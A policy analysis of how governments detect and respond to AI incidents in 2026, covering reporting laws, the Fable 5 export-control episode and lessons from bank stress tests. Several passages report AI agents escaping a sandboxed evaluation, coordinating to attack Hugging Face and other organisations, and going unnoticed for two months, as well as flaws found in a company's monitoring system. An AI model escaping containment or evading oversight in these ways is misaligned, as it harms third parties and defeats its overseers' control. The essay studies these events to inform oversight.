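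An incident report is useful only if the office receiving it can understand it. The EU AI Office is the best placed to do so, though its small safety team also has to evaluate models and investigate companies. California's emergency office runs its reporting portal through its cybersecurity centre, which presumably knows a lot about security breaches, but it isn't clear who there could judge whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning of something worse. The emergency office would also need to persuade the state's attorney general to act, since the attorney general enforces the law. New York has given the job to people with long experience of supervising banks and little of supervising AI, and they have yet to receive a report under the new law. Illinois pays for less in-house expertise because auditors do the technical work, but the state still needs someone who can recognise a poor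 audit.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement may matter more than the incident reports, and is one of the few that apply to unreleased models. Developers must send the summaries every three months by default, but can choose another "reasonable schedule". They only have to summarise assessments they have made, so a company that looks for risks less carefully has less to report.

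### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of these laws. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and searched for the answers to the test. About 1,200 of them found a message board the agents were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. But for two months nobody realised what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

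Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and told law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Benifei complained that European officials learned of the break-in from a blog post.

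More cases then came to light.

| Incident | Who noticed or revealed it | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic's Claude models gain access to three outside companies, from April | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosure | No |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website, in May | Reuters, months later | No |
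| Agents in AISI's own tests target real people and organisations, in July | AISI, after three days | No; AISI is a British government body |

The first three incidents fell outside SB 53 because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does some dangerously deceptive behaviour, unless it happens during a safety evaluation of the kind OpenAI was running. An official from California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

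The EU's duty fits this incident more closely because the code mentions cyberattacks. But LawAI has warned that the duty could miss such incidents, and the Commission could not yet enforce it in July. The United States had no such duty at the federal level.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow definition by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The argument has some merit, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But few incidents have been recorded so far. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions by May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In November, California's attorney general referred to 80 known incidents. Even ten times that many in a single year would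 average only about three reports per working day.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have a limited effect, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. California's panel wants to cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would save 13 days, but OpenAI's agents had been at work for about two months. To catch such an incident earlier, a law would have to require developers to monitor their own models properly. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But a company's monitoring can be weak. When a METR employee and another researcher spent three weeks attacking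 OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the autumn, they found several new vulnerabilities.

Two bills in Congress would fill the federal gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would also require reports, but only of incidents that might lead to a catastrophe. The first bill is better designed for monitoring because a government most needs early reports of dangerous capabilities and near misses. Neither bill has become law, and the Commerce Department's experts would presumably have to come from CAISI, which is already short of money and has no permanent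 director.

### Investigating after a report

An incident report is usually only a first account, and someone then has to find out what happened. OpenAI invited three outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to do this. They spent six days at its offices, the only place where they could study the agents' logs. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. They could study only part of the two months, one week according to The Indian Express but 18 days according to Mission Local.

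They still learned a great deal, but they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day, which suggests a shorter visit would have produced a much less accurate report. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The logs were also far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The model tended to accept the agents' own explanations of their actions. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Government investigators would have the same difficulty. They should at least use models from more than one developer and have people check a random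 sample of the logs.

### Other ways to find out

Employees often know about a problem before any official does. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, but this leaves out many others who might notice a problem. California's panel would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, an improvement that would take little effort. But whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside the company understands, and in the Hugging Face case it seems that nobody there understood the problem for two months.

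A government can also use existing legal powers to demand information about AI safety incidents. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it may not ask the questions that a safety researcher would. It also has no obvious reason to share the answers with CAISI during an investigation.

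Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose documents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. The case may eventually show what the company knew in May, which the outside researchers had agreed not to investigate. It will probably take years, so any evidence it produces can help improve rules but will come too late to serve as a warning.

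Audits are more regular. In September 2026 California passed laws to create a framework for independent AI audits and a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A METR employee told state senators that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. The panel therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies choose them. Its report also says auditors should give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

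### Progress that only the company can see

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, shows why redactions matter. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though that estimate is very uncertain.

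An outsider would have struggled to see this, because the estimate relies partly on three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A government that tested every model on release would still have missed most of the evidence.

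Asking the company's staff would not have worked either. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Officials also could not have relied on the company's own reports. METR said in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR later found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These problems need not reflect bad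 faith, because METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the data. But if a long public report can leave an outdated impression, the short summary of internal risks that SB 53 requires can too.

METR's conclusions might also be wrong. The benchmark scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other experts can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

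This is a decent reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a government body with secure computers and clearances. Such a body could check METR's calculations and publish whether it agreed, without revealing the cause. It would need strong security, because an office holding several developers' research secrets would attract much more determined thieves than METR has. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. The study also depended on an invitation from Anthropic, and a developer with something worse to hide might not have sent one.

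### Signs that monitoring is failing

A monitoring system can look healthy for years because nothing has tested it. Some signs are visible from outside:

- Officials first hear of a serious incident from its victim, a journalist or a company's blog. One late discovery may be bad luck, but in the summer of 2026 it happened repeatedly.
- Few reports arrive while other people's counts of incidents keep rising. Either the legal definition is too narrow or companies aren't complying, and officials should be able to say which.
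- Legislators can't tell whether anyone obeys the law. The chair of the California Assembly committee that held the August hearing said this was "unclear" for SB 53, seven months after it took effect.
- The government's estimates of progress use only released models.
- Developers decide which dates, records and questions an investigation covers.
- The people who receive reports never ask a follow-up question. Technical reports are rarely complete the first time, so silence usually means that nobody has understood them.
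- Nobody can name a decision that a report changed.

A government can check most of these without waiting for a real incident. It could ask a developer to send a realistic practice report, then measure how long the report takes to reach someone who understands it.

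## Responding when a dangerous model or incident appears

Once someone in government understands an incident report, a good response has five steps: confirming the report, naming a lead agency, choosing a measure, telling the people it affects, and reviewing the measure until it can safely end. In June 2026 the US government took some of these steps in the wrong order when it restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

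### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. The government intervened after researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

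| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use them, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
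| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence for foreign nationals "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

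The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that the letter cites, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

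Neither ground clearly applied. The law firm points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress is considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Export controls were also an odd response to a weakness that anyone could exploit, because an American criminal would not have needed a licence.

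### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

Anthropic, the government and outside experts have given different accounts of the risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only spoken evidence and no details of their concern. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that other public models could do the same things.

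Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added test results on 30 June in which several less capable models, including one from China, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. The company also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published those tests, so the public has only Anthropic's description of them.

The government's account is much shorter. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, and the department declined to comment at the time. A senior official told Axios only that Lutnick was "fixing a problem" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the controls ended after the department had reviewed the national security concerns. Lutnick then said Anthropic had agreed to look for security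 risks and fix them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. These terms, quoted in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), are promises about the future and don't explain what was wrong with Fable 5 in June.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the technical question. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with a former head of security at Facebook who had organised an open letter against the order. Stamos had seen no evidence that Amazon got Fable 5 to do anything that older American models and Chinese models could not. But he also partly blamed Anthropic because it had promoted Mythos as far more capable than any other model. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the models' reported abilities gave it a factual basis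 for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

On the public evidence, the order was probably a false alarm about this particular weakness, though officials may have had other evidence they did not share. It was still reasonable for them to act quickly, because the model was three days old and its unrestricted version was probably the best in the world at finding software flaws.

### Confirming the report

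To confirm a report like Amazon's, testers should reproduce the problem and then try the same thing on older models. If the older models can do it too, suspending the new one achieves little, because attackers can switch to an older one.

This comparison can be made quickly, and Anthropic had a first version by the time it published its statement on the evening of 12 June. CAISI had the staff to do the same and, Transformer reported, had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Yet according to Transformer, CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the order. The government therefore had enough skill but lacked a procedure requiring whoever signed the letter to ask CAISI first.

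Acting quickly does seem to have made the decision less accurate here, but a response can be both fast and accurate. If the weakness had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a full evaluation could have given attackers a week to use it. A suspension that ended automatically after three days would have protected the public while CAISI ran the comparison. Officials would then have had to decide on Monday evening whether the results justified extending it.

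They also had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass has to be. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
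- How easily can other people find it?

This would be a useful common language. The bypass in June would score low on the first question if Anthropic is right about the older models. But companies that sell AI models have an interest in low scores, so a testing body should do its own scoring, and the government should decide which score requires action.

After an incident, officials also have to find out who or what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down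 networks if an AI system had acted on its own. They thought the government could not do both.

Nine months after RAND published the report, the break-in at Hugging Face raised the same problem on a far smaller scale. It looked at first like the work of a human attacker, and a government that had blamed a foreign state in the first few days would have found the accusation hard to take back.

### Deciding who leads

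It was hard to tell who was in charge of the US response. Lutnick signed the letter, but Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, held separate technical meetings. Axios reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

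Transformer also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions. The list does not include CAISI's director or anyone else who ran an organisation that tests AI models, though some of the seven may have had good technical advisers.

A written plan would have settled most of this in advance. The testing body probably shouldn't lead, since decisions like this involve diplomacy and economic damage as well as software. The plan should name one official who decides, and require that official to get a written technical opinion first, even if it is only a page long. It should also give companies one number to call, because a security researcher at a small company who finds the next problem probably can't reach a cabinet member on a Friday, as Amazon's chief executive can.

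### Choosing a measure

Governments can choose from at least five kinds of measure. The lightest need no legal authority, and the law is least clear on the heaviest.

| Measure | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | No special authority needed | No special authority needed | No special authority needed |
| Ask for a fix | Developer's consent | Developer's consent | The Commission can require one if an evaluation raises serious concerns |
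| Limit access to trusted users | Developer's consent, or a disputed use of export controls | Developer's consent | The Commission can restrict the model |
| Suspend the model | A disputed use of export controls | No ordinary power; perhaps emergency regulations | The Commission can withdraw it from the EU market |
| Cut off computing power | The cloud company's consent or a court order | The cloud company's consent, or perhaps emergency regulations | The cloud company's consent or national law, since the Commission's powers under the AI Act are over the model's provider |

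**Warning defenders** takes few resources and works best when they can protect themselves. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because companies such as Mozilla could use a private version of the model to fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. A few weeks' notice might have been enough. Vaccines, protective equipment, disease surveillance and other defences against a new pathogen take far longer to prepare.

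**Asking for a fix** would probably have been enough in June. Anthropic built a new filter in about two weeks. It blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to the older model until the new filter was ready. Defenders would have lost a useful tool for about two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

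**Limiting access** lets defenders use a model before others can. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, without a formal order. The request was faster and gentler than a licence requirement, but it left nothing for a court to review. A company that wants government contracts may also find such a request hard to refuse.

**Suspension** is right when a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere and a fix will take time. It works only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once people have downloaded an open model, a government can only issue warnings and strengthen defences. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that security agencies without a way to assess open models will persuade politicians to ban them outright. They recommend that CAISI build tests that assume attackers will remove an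 open model's safeguards.

**Cutting off computing power** is a response to a model that someone has stolen or that is acting on its own. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to shut down only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, how to coordinate with the companies that ran it, or whether a shutdown switch would still work on a system that an AI had taken over. Some wanted physical switches, and participants in two of the exercises discussed the security and civil-rights problems of fitting these to many products.

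Officials who have prepared only the heaviest measures will tend to use them. A government can avoid this by agreeing on lighter measures with developers beforehand, including how quickly each company can limit a single function, verify its trusted users or return to an older model. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, even Lutnick's letter would have done much less damage.

### Telling the people affected

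People who lose access to a model need to know how long it will be unavailable and whether using it was safe. In June they got most of their information from Anthropic, which was disputing the facts with the government.

Stamos thought it was lucky that Fable 5 was so new, because few companies had built important systems on it. Stamos believed there would have been serious failures around the world if the government had instead withdrawn Claude Opus 4.8, which was older and more widely used. Most companies cannot automatically switch to another model, and those that can have rarely tested the switch. Before suspending a widely used model, officials should therefore find out which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it, and give them a few hours' notice if the danger allows.

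Foreign governments were in a similar position. The EU spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House also warns that cutting off foreign safety institutes reduces the evidence available in a shared crisis. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so the order shut out some of the people best able to judge the reported weakness. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, which may well have slowed the fix.

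A week before the order, a presidential memorandum said that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the United States then did much the same to allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Some European politicians now cite the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American technology.

A phone call would have helped, though it wouldn't have prevented all of this. Chatham House recommends setting up emergency back-channels between decision-makers in different countries before a crisis. AISI and CAISI have already agreed to share research and testing, so they could handle the technical side of such a channel.

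The government can inform the public a little later. Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models might have the same problem. The department could have done this without describing the bypass.

### Reviewing and lifting the measure

Stamos compared the order with the Federal Aviation Administration grounding a Boeing plane. Boeing knows why the plane is grounded and what it must do to get it flying again, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet and no deadline for a review of the order.

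The Commerce Department sensibly lifted the controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, in which he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, but Lutnick didn't explain what had changed since 12 June.

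CAISI tested the new filter in about two weeks, and its results may have influenced the decision to lift the controls. If so, this was the government's best use of its technical staff in the episode. But the terms Lutnick announced don't mention test results. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises will probably improve future testing, but they also make it harder to know whether the government lifted the controls because Fable 5 had become safe enough or because Anthropic had offered enough in return.

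A good order would include the conditions for lifting it. For Fable 5, the condition could have been that CAISI could no longer reproduce the bypass, or had confirmed that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. After the order is lifted, someone who had no part in the decision should check whether it was right and publish what they can. The government has not published such a review.

### Plans written before the emergency

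Researchers had already recommended most of what was missing in June. Two years earlier, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, looked at how the US government would handle a loss of control over AI, a theft of model weights and a way around a public model's safeguards that helped people develop biological weapons. Among other things, they recommended:

- regular interviews with developers' employees
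- a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency
- inspectors inside AI companies, as at nuclear plants
- an emergency unit that alerts national security advisers
- written plans, with triggers that say when to activate them
- regular drills
- a clear division of responsibilities between agencies.

Most of the ten recommendations would be cheap. A hotline and a clear division of responsibilities would have helped in June. The inspectors would be more expensive and would need either a new law or the companies' agreement. The recommendations don't include a power to stop a model, so a government could have followed all of them and still resorted to export controls.

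In a September 2025 report on AI security incidents, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in Britain, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were fragile (Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The centre proposed a framework modelled on Britain's approach to biological security, which covers anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to threats. An AI bill would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models during a crisis. It would also require companies to report serious incidents. Britain has no such law yet, and in a Commons debate in June 2026 a speaker still described the country as "helpless to act in an AI emergency" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

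*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report published in July 2025 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Participants in the exercises covered by RAND's October 2025 report, also on loss of control, wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They thought the government had neither worked out how to do this nor built what it would need.

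The exercises are modest evidence because each lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 participants, many of them analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and the organisers chose an extreme scenario. They show more about what experienced people would ask for than about what would work. Still, participants identified several steps that would help regardless of who was behind an attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. A government can start on these without settling how likely a rogue AI is. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly separates response, meaning containing and neutralising an AI system, from resilience, meaning preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand.

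In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria to supply the missing threshold for an international response, and test them on ten incidents. Three kinds of event trigger escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt yet: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from international health rules, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. For other incidents, officials ask how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether several small incidents share a cause.

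The criteria escalated five of the ten incidents, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use ricin, which the paper classifies as a near miss, so the criteria can miss warnings.

They would probably have handled the incidents of summer 2026 better than governments did. The escape of OpenAI's agents was a developer's loss of control, so it would have triggered immediate escalation. California's law did not require a report of it. The Fable 5 bypass fits none of the three triggers and had caused no known harm, so it would probably have produced an alert at most.

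Other governments are working on the same problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The paper finds that developers' own safety policies, which set out in advance what measures to take depending on test results, fit well with the early stages of China's existing emergency system.

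Governments can also let emergency plans lapse. Before the Second World War, every British government department had detailed instructions for the move to war, including checklists and staff rosters. Britain abandoned this "War Book" in 2004, according to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*. A plan for AI emergencies will go out of date much faster, so officials should rehearse it often enough to notice when a phone number stops working or a company changes how it runs its models.

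### Emergency powers and their abuse

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why this worries people. In February 2026, during an argument over military use of the company's models, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. It was the first American company to receive the label, according to Chatham House. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The two sides were still in court in July.

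The label is hard to take at face value. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A government that really thought the company might sabotage its systems would be unlikely to want that help.

This history made people suspicious of the June order. Stamos gave two possible explanations for the order. The charitable one was that officials were worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they didn't fully understand. The other was that they were looking for an excuse to punish a company that had refused to submit to them.

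Some evidence supports the harsher explanation. Officials restricted only Anthropic's models and gave no reason, although other companies' models could reportedly do the same things. But the warning came from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and had little to gain from the shutdown. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and senior officials pressed for Anthropic's models to be restored. Overreaction seems more likely, but nobody outside the government can be sure because it published no reasons for the order.

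This kind of secrecy also discourages developers from warning the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a developer that discovers its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its executives may hesitate to tell the government if doing so might lead to an arbitrary crackdown, and the government would then lose the early notice it most needs.

Rinehart makes the broader criticism that companies' freedom to release their models increasingly depends on secret standards and officials' discretion. Companies formally keep that freedom, and the government has declared no emergency and suspended no law. The criticism fairly describes what happened in June. It is also a reason to define the government's power in law, since the government lacked a suitable law and acted anyway, using one written for something else.

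Four safeguards would make an emergency power harder to abuse.

**A trigger** limits when officials can use the power. It should depend on evidence that a testing body can check, such as test results showing that a model gives attackers an ability they can't get from existing models. It should apply to every model with the same ability, so that a government can't suspend one company's product and ignore its rivals'. Triggers can be too narrow, as California's definition of a critical safety incident was, so the law should let officials act for a few days on an unforeseen danger if they explain why in writing.

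A time limit makes officials justify a measure again before extending it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is a useful example. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, among other things, and the regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Thirty days is too long for AI models. The order in June lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would have made no difference. A better design would allow a measure to last three days on an official's signature, and longer only with a written finding from the testing body.

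**Court review** gives the company, and perhaps its customers, a way to object. One of Anthropic's customers, a business with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority. But a short order can end before a judge rules on it, and the department could then issue a similar one while the legal question remains open. The law could require a hearing within days, before a judge who can see classified evidence with help from an independent technical expert. Even a fast ruling can't restore the days customers have already lost, so court review mainly deters future misuse.

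**Legislative review** catches a pattern that a single court case might miss. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. A similar rule in the United States would have put the order before Congress around 19 June, while Fable 5 was still offline and Commerce had yet to give a reason. Legislators from the president's party might have approved it anyway, but they would at least have had to ask what it was for, and CAISI's director would have been an obvious witness.

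These safeguards would slow a response only slightly, because officials could still act first and explain within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It had an obvious interest in saying so, having just lost its newest product to an unexplained order, but its rivals also have good reason to want such a law because they could easily face a similar order.

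## What banking, pandemics, aviation and nuclear power show

Emergency plans for AI are mostly untried. Governments have a much longer record with banks, epidemics, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where officials have also had to act on dangers they only partly understood. The questions for each field are what officials didn't know, which rules already applied, what skill, legal authority and money the state had, and which of these most limited the result.

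### The bank stress tests of 2009

Early in 2009 nobody knew how much more money America's largest banks would lose on bad loans. Investors couldn't tell the sound banks from the failing ones, so they distrusted them all. The existing rules didn't help, because at the end of 2008 all 19 of the largest banks held more capital than the regulatory minimum, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). (Capital is roughly the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.)

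On 25 February the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and two other regulators began testing whether each bank could survive a worse recession than forecasters expected. They published the results ten weeks later, on 7 May. The team of more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists (Bernanke, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009) was larger than the entire staff of the EU AI Office.

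The regulators wrote two scenarios, one based on the consensus forecast and one with higher unemployment and a deeper fall in output and house prices. They gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18% to 20% of credit card lending over two years in the worse scenario. Each bank estimated its own losses and could depart from the range only if it had evidence. The regulators then checked the estimates against detailed loan records and their own models, and calculated how much capital each bank would need to stay above a set target until the end of 2010.

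In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in two years. They would lose 9.1% of their lending, a higher share than American banks lost even in the 1930s. Ten of the banks together needed $185 billion more capital. Asset sales, restructuring and better earnings than the scenario assumed had already covered about $110 billion, so the ten banks still had to raise $75 billion.

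The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had raised their share of the capital by the November deadline. The exception was GMAC, a car lender, which took $3.8 billion of public money in December.

The scenario was wrong in places. For example, it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but the true figure was 9.3%. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) compared the banks' losses that year with half of the test's two-year estimates and found that they were generally lower than the test had allowed for. Losses on ordinary mortgages were 1.9%, against an allowance of at least 3.5%, while losses on credit cards were 10.1%, slightly above the allowance. The regulators had left enough margin to be wrong about the economy and still end up with stronger banks. Leaving such a margin suits an uncertain danger better than relying on a single forecast, but somebody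 still has to decide how bad a scenario to plan for, and some critics in 2009 thought this one was too mild.

Technical skill would have achieved much less without legal authority. The regulators could demand detailed records from every bank. A bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan, which its supervisor had to approve, and six months to carry it out. AISI and CAISI cannot demand records or require corrective plans.

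Public money mattered too, although it is harder to say how much. The Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately, and closed that programme in November without investing anything. But the government already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks, and private investors may have come back partly because they knew the Treasury would step in if they didn't. GAO reports that some observers warned against publishing such results without public money to back the banks, because this could start runs on the weaker ones.

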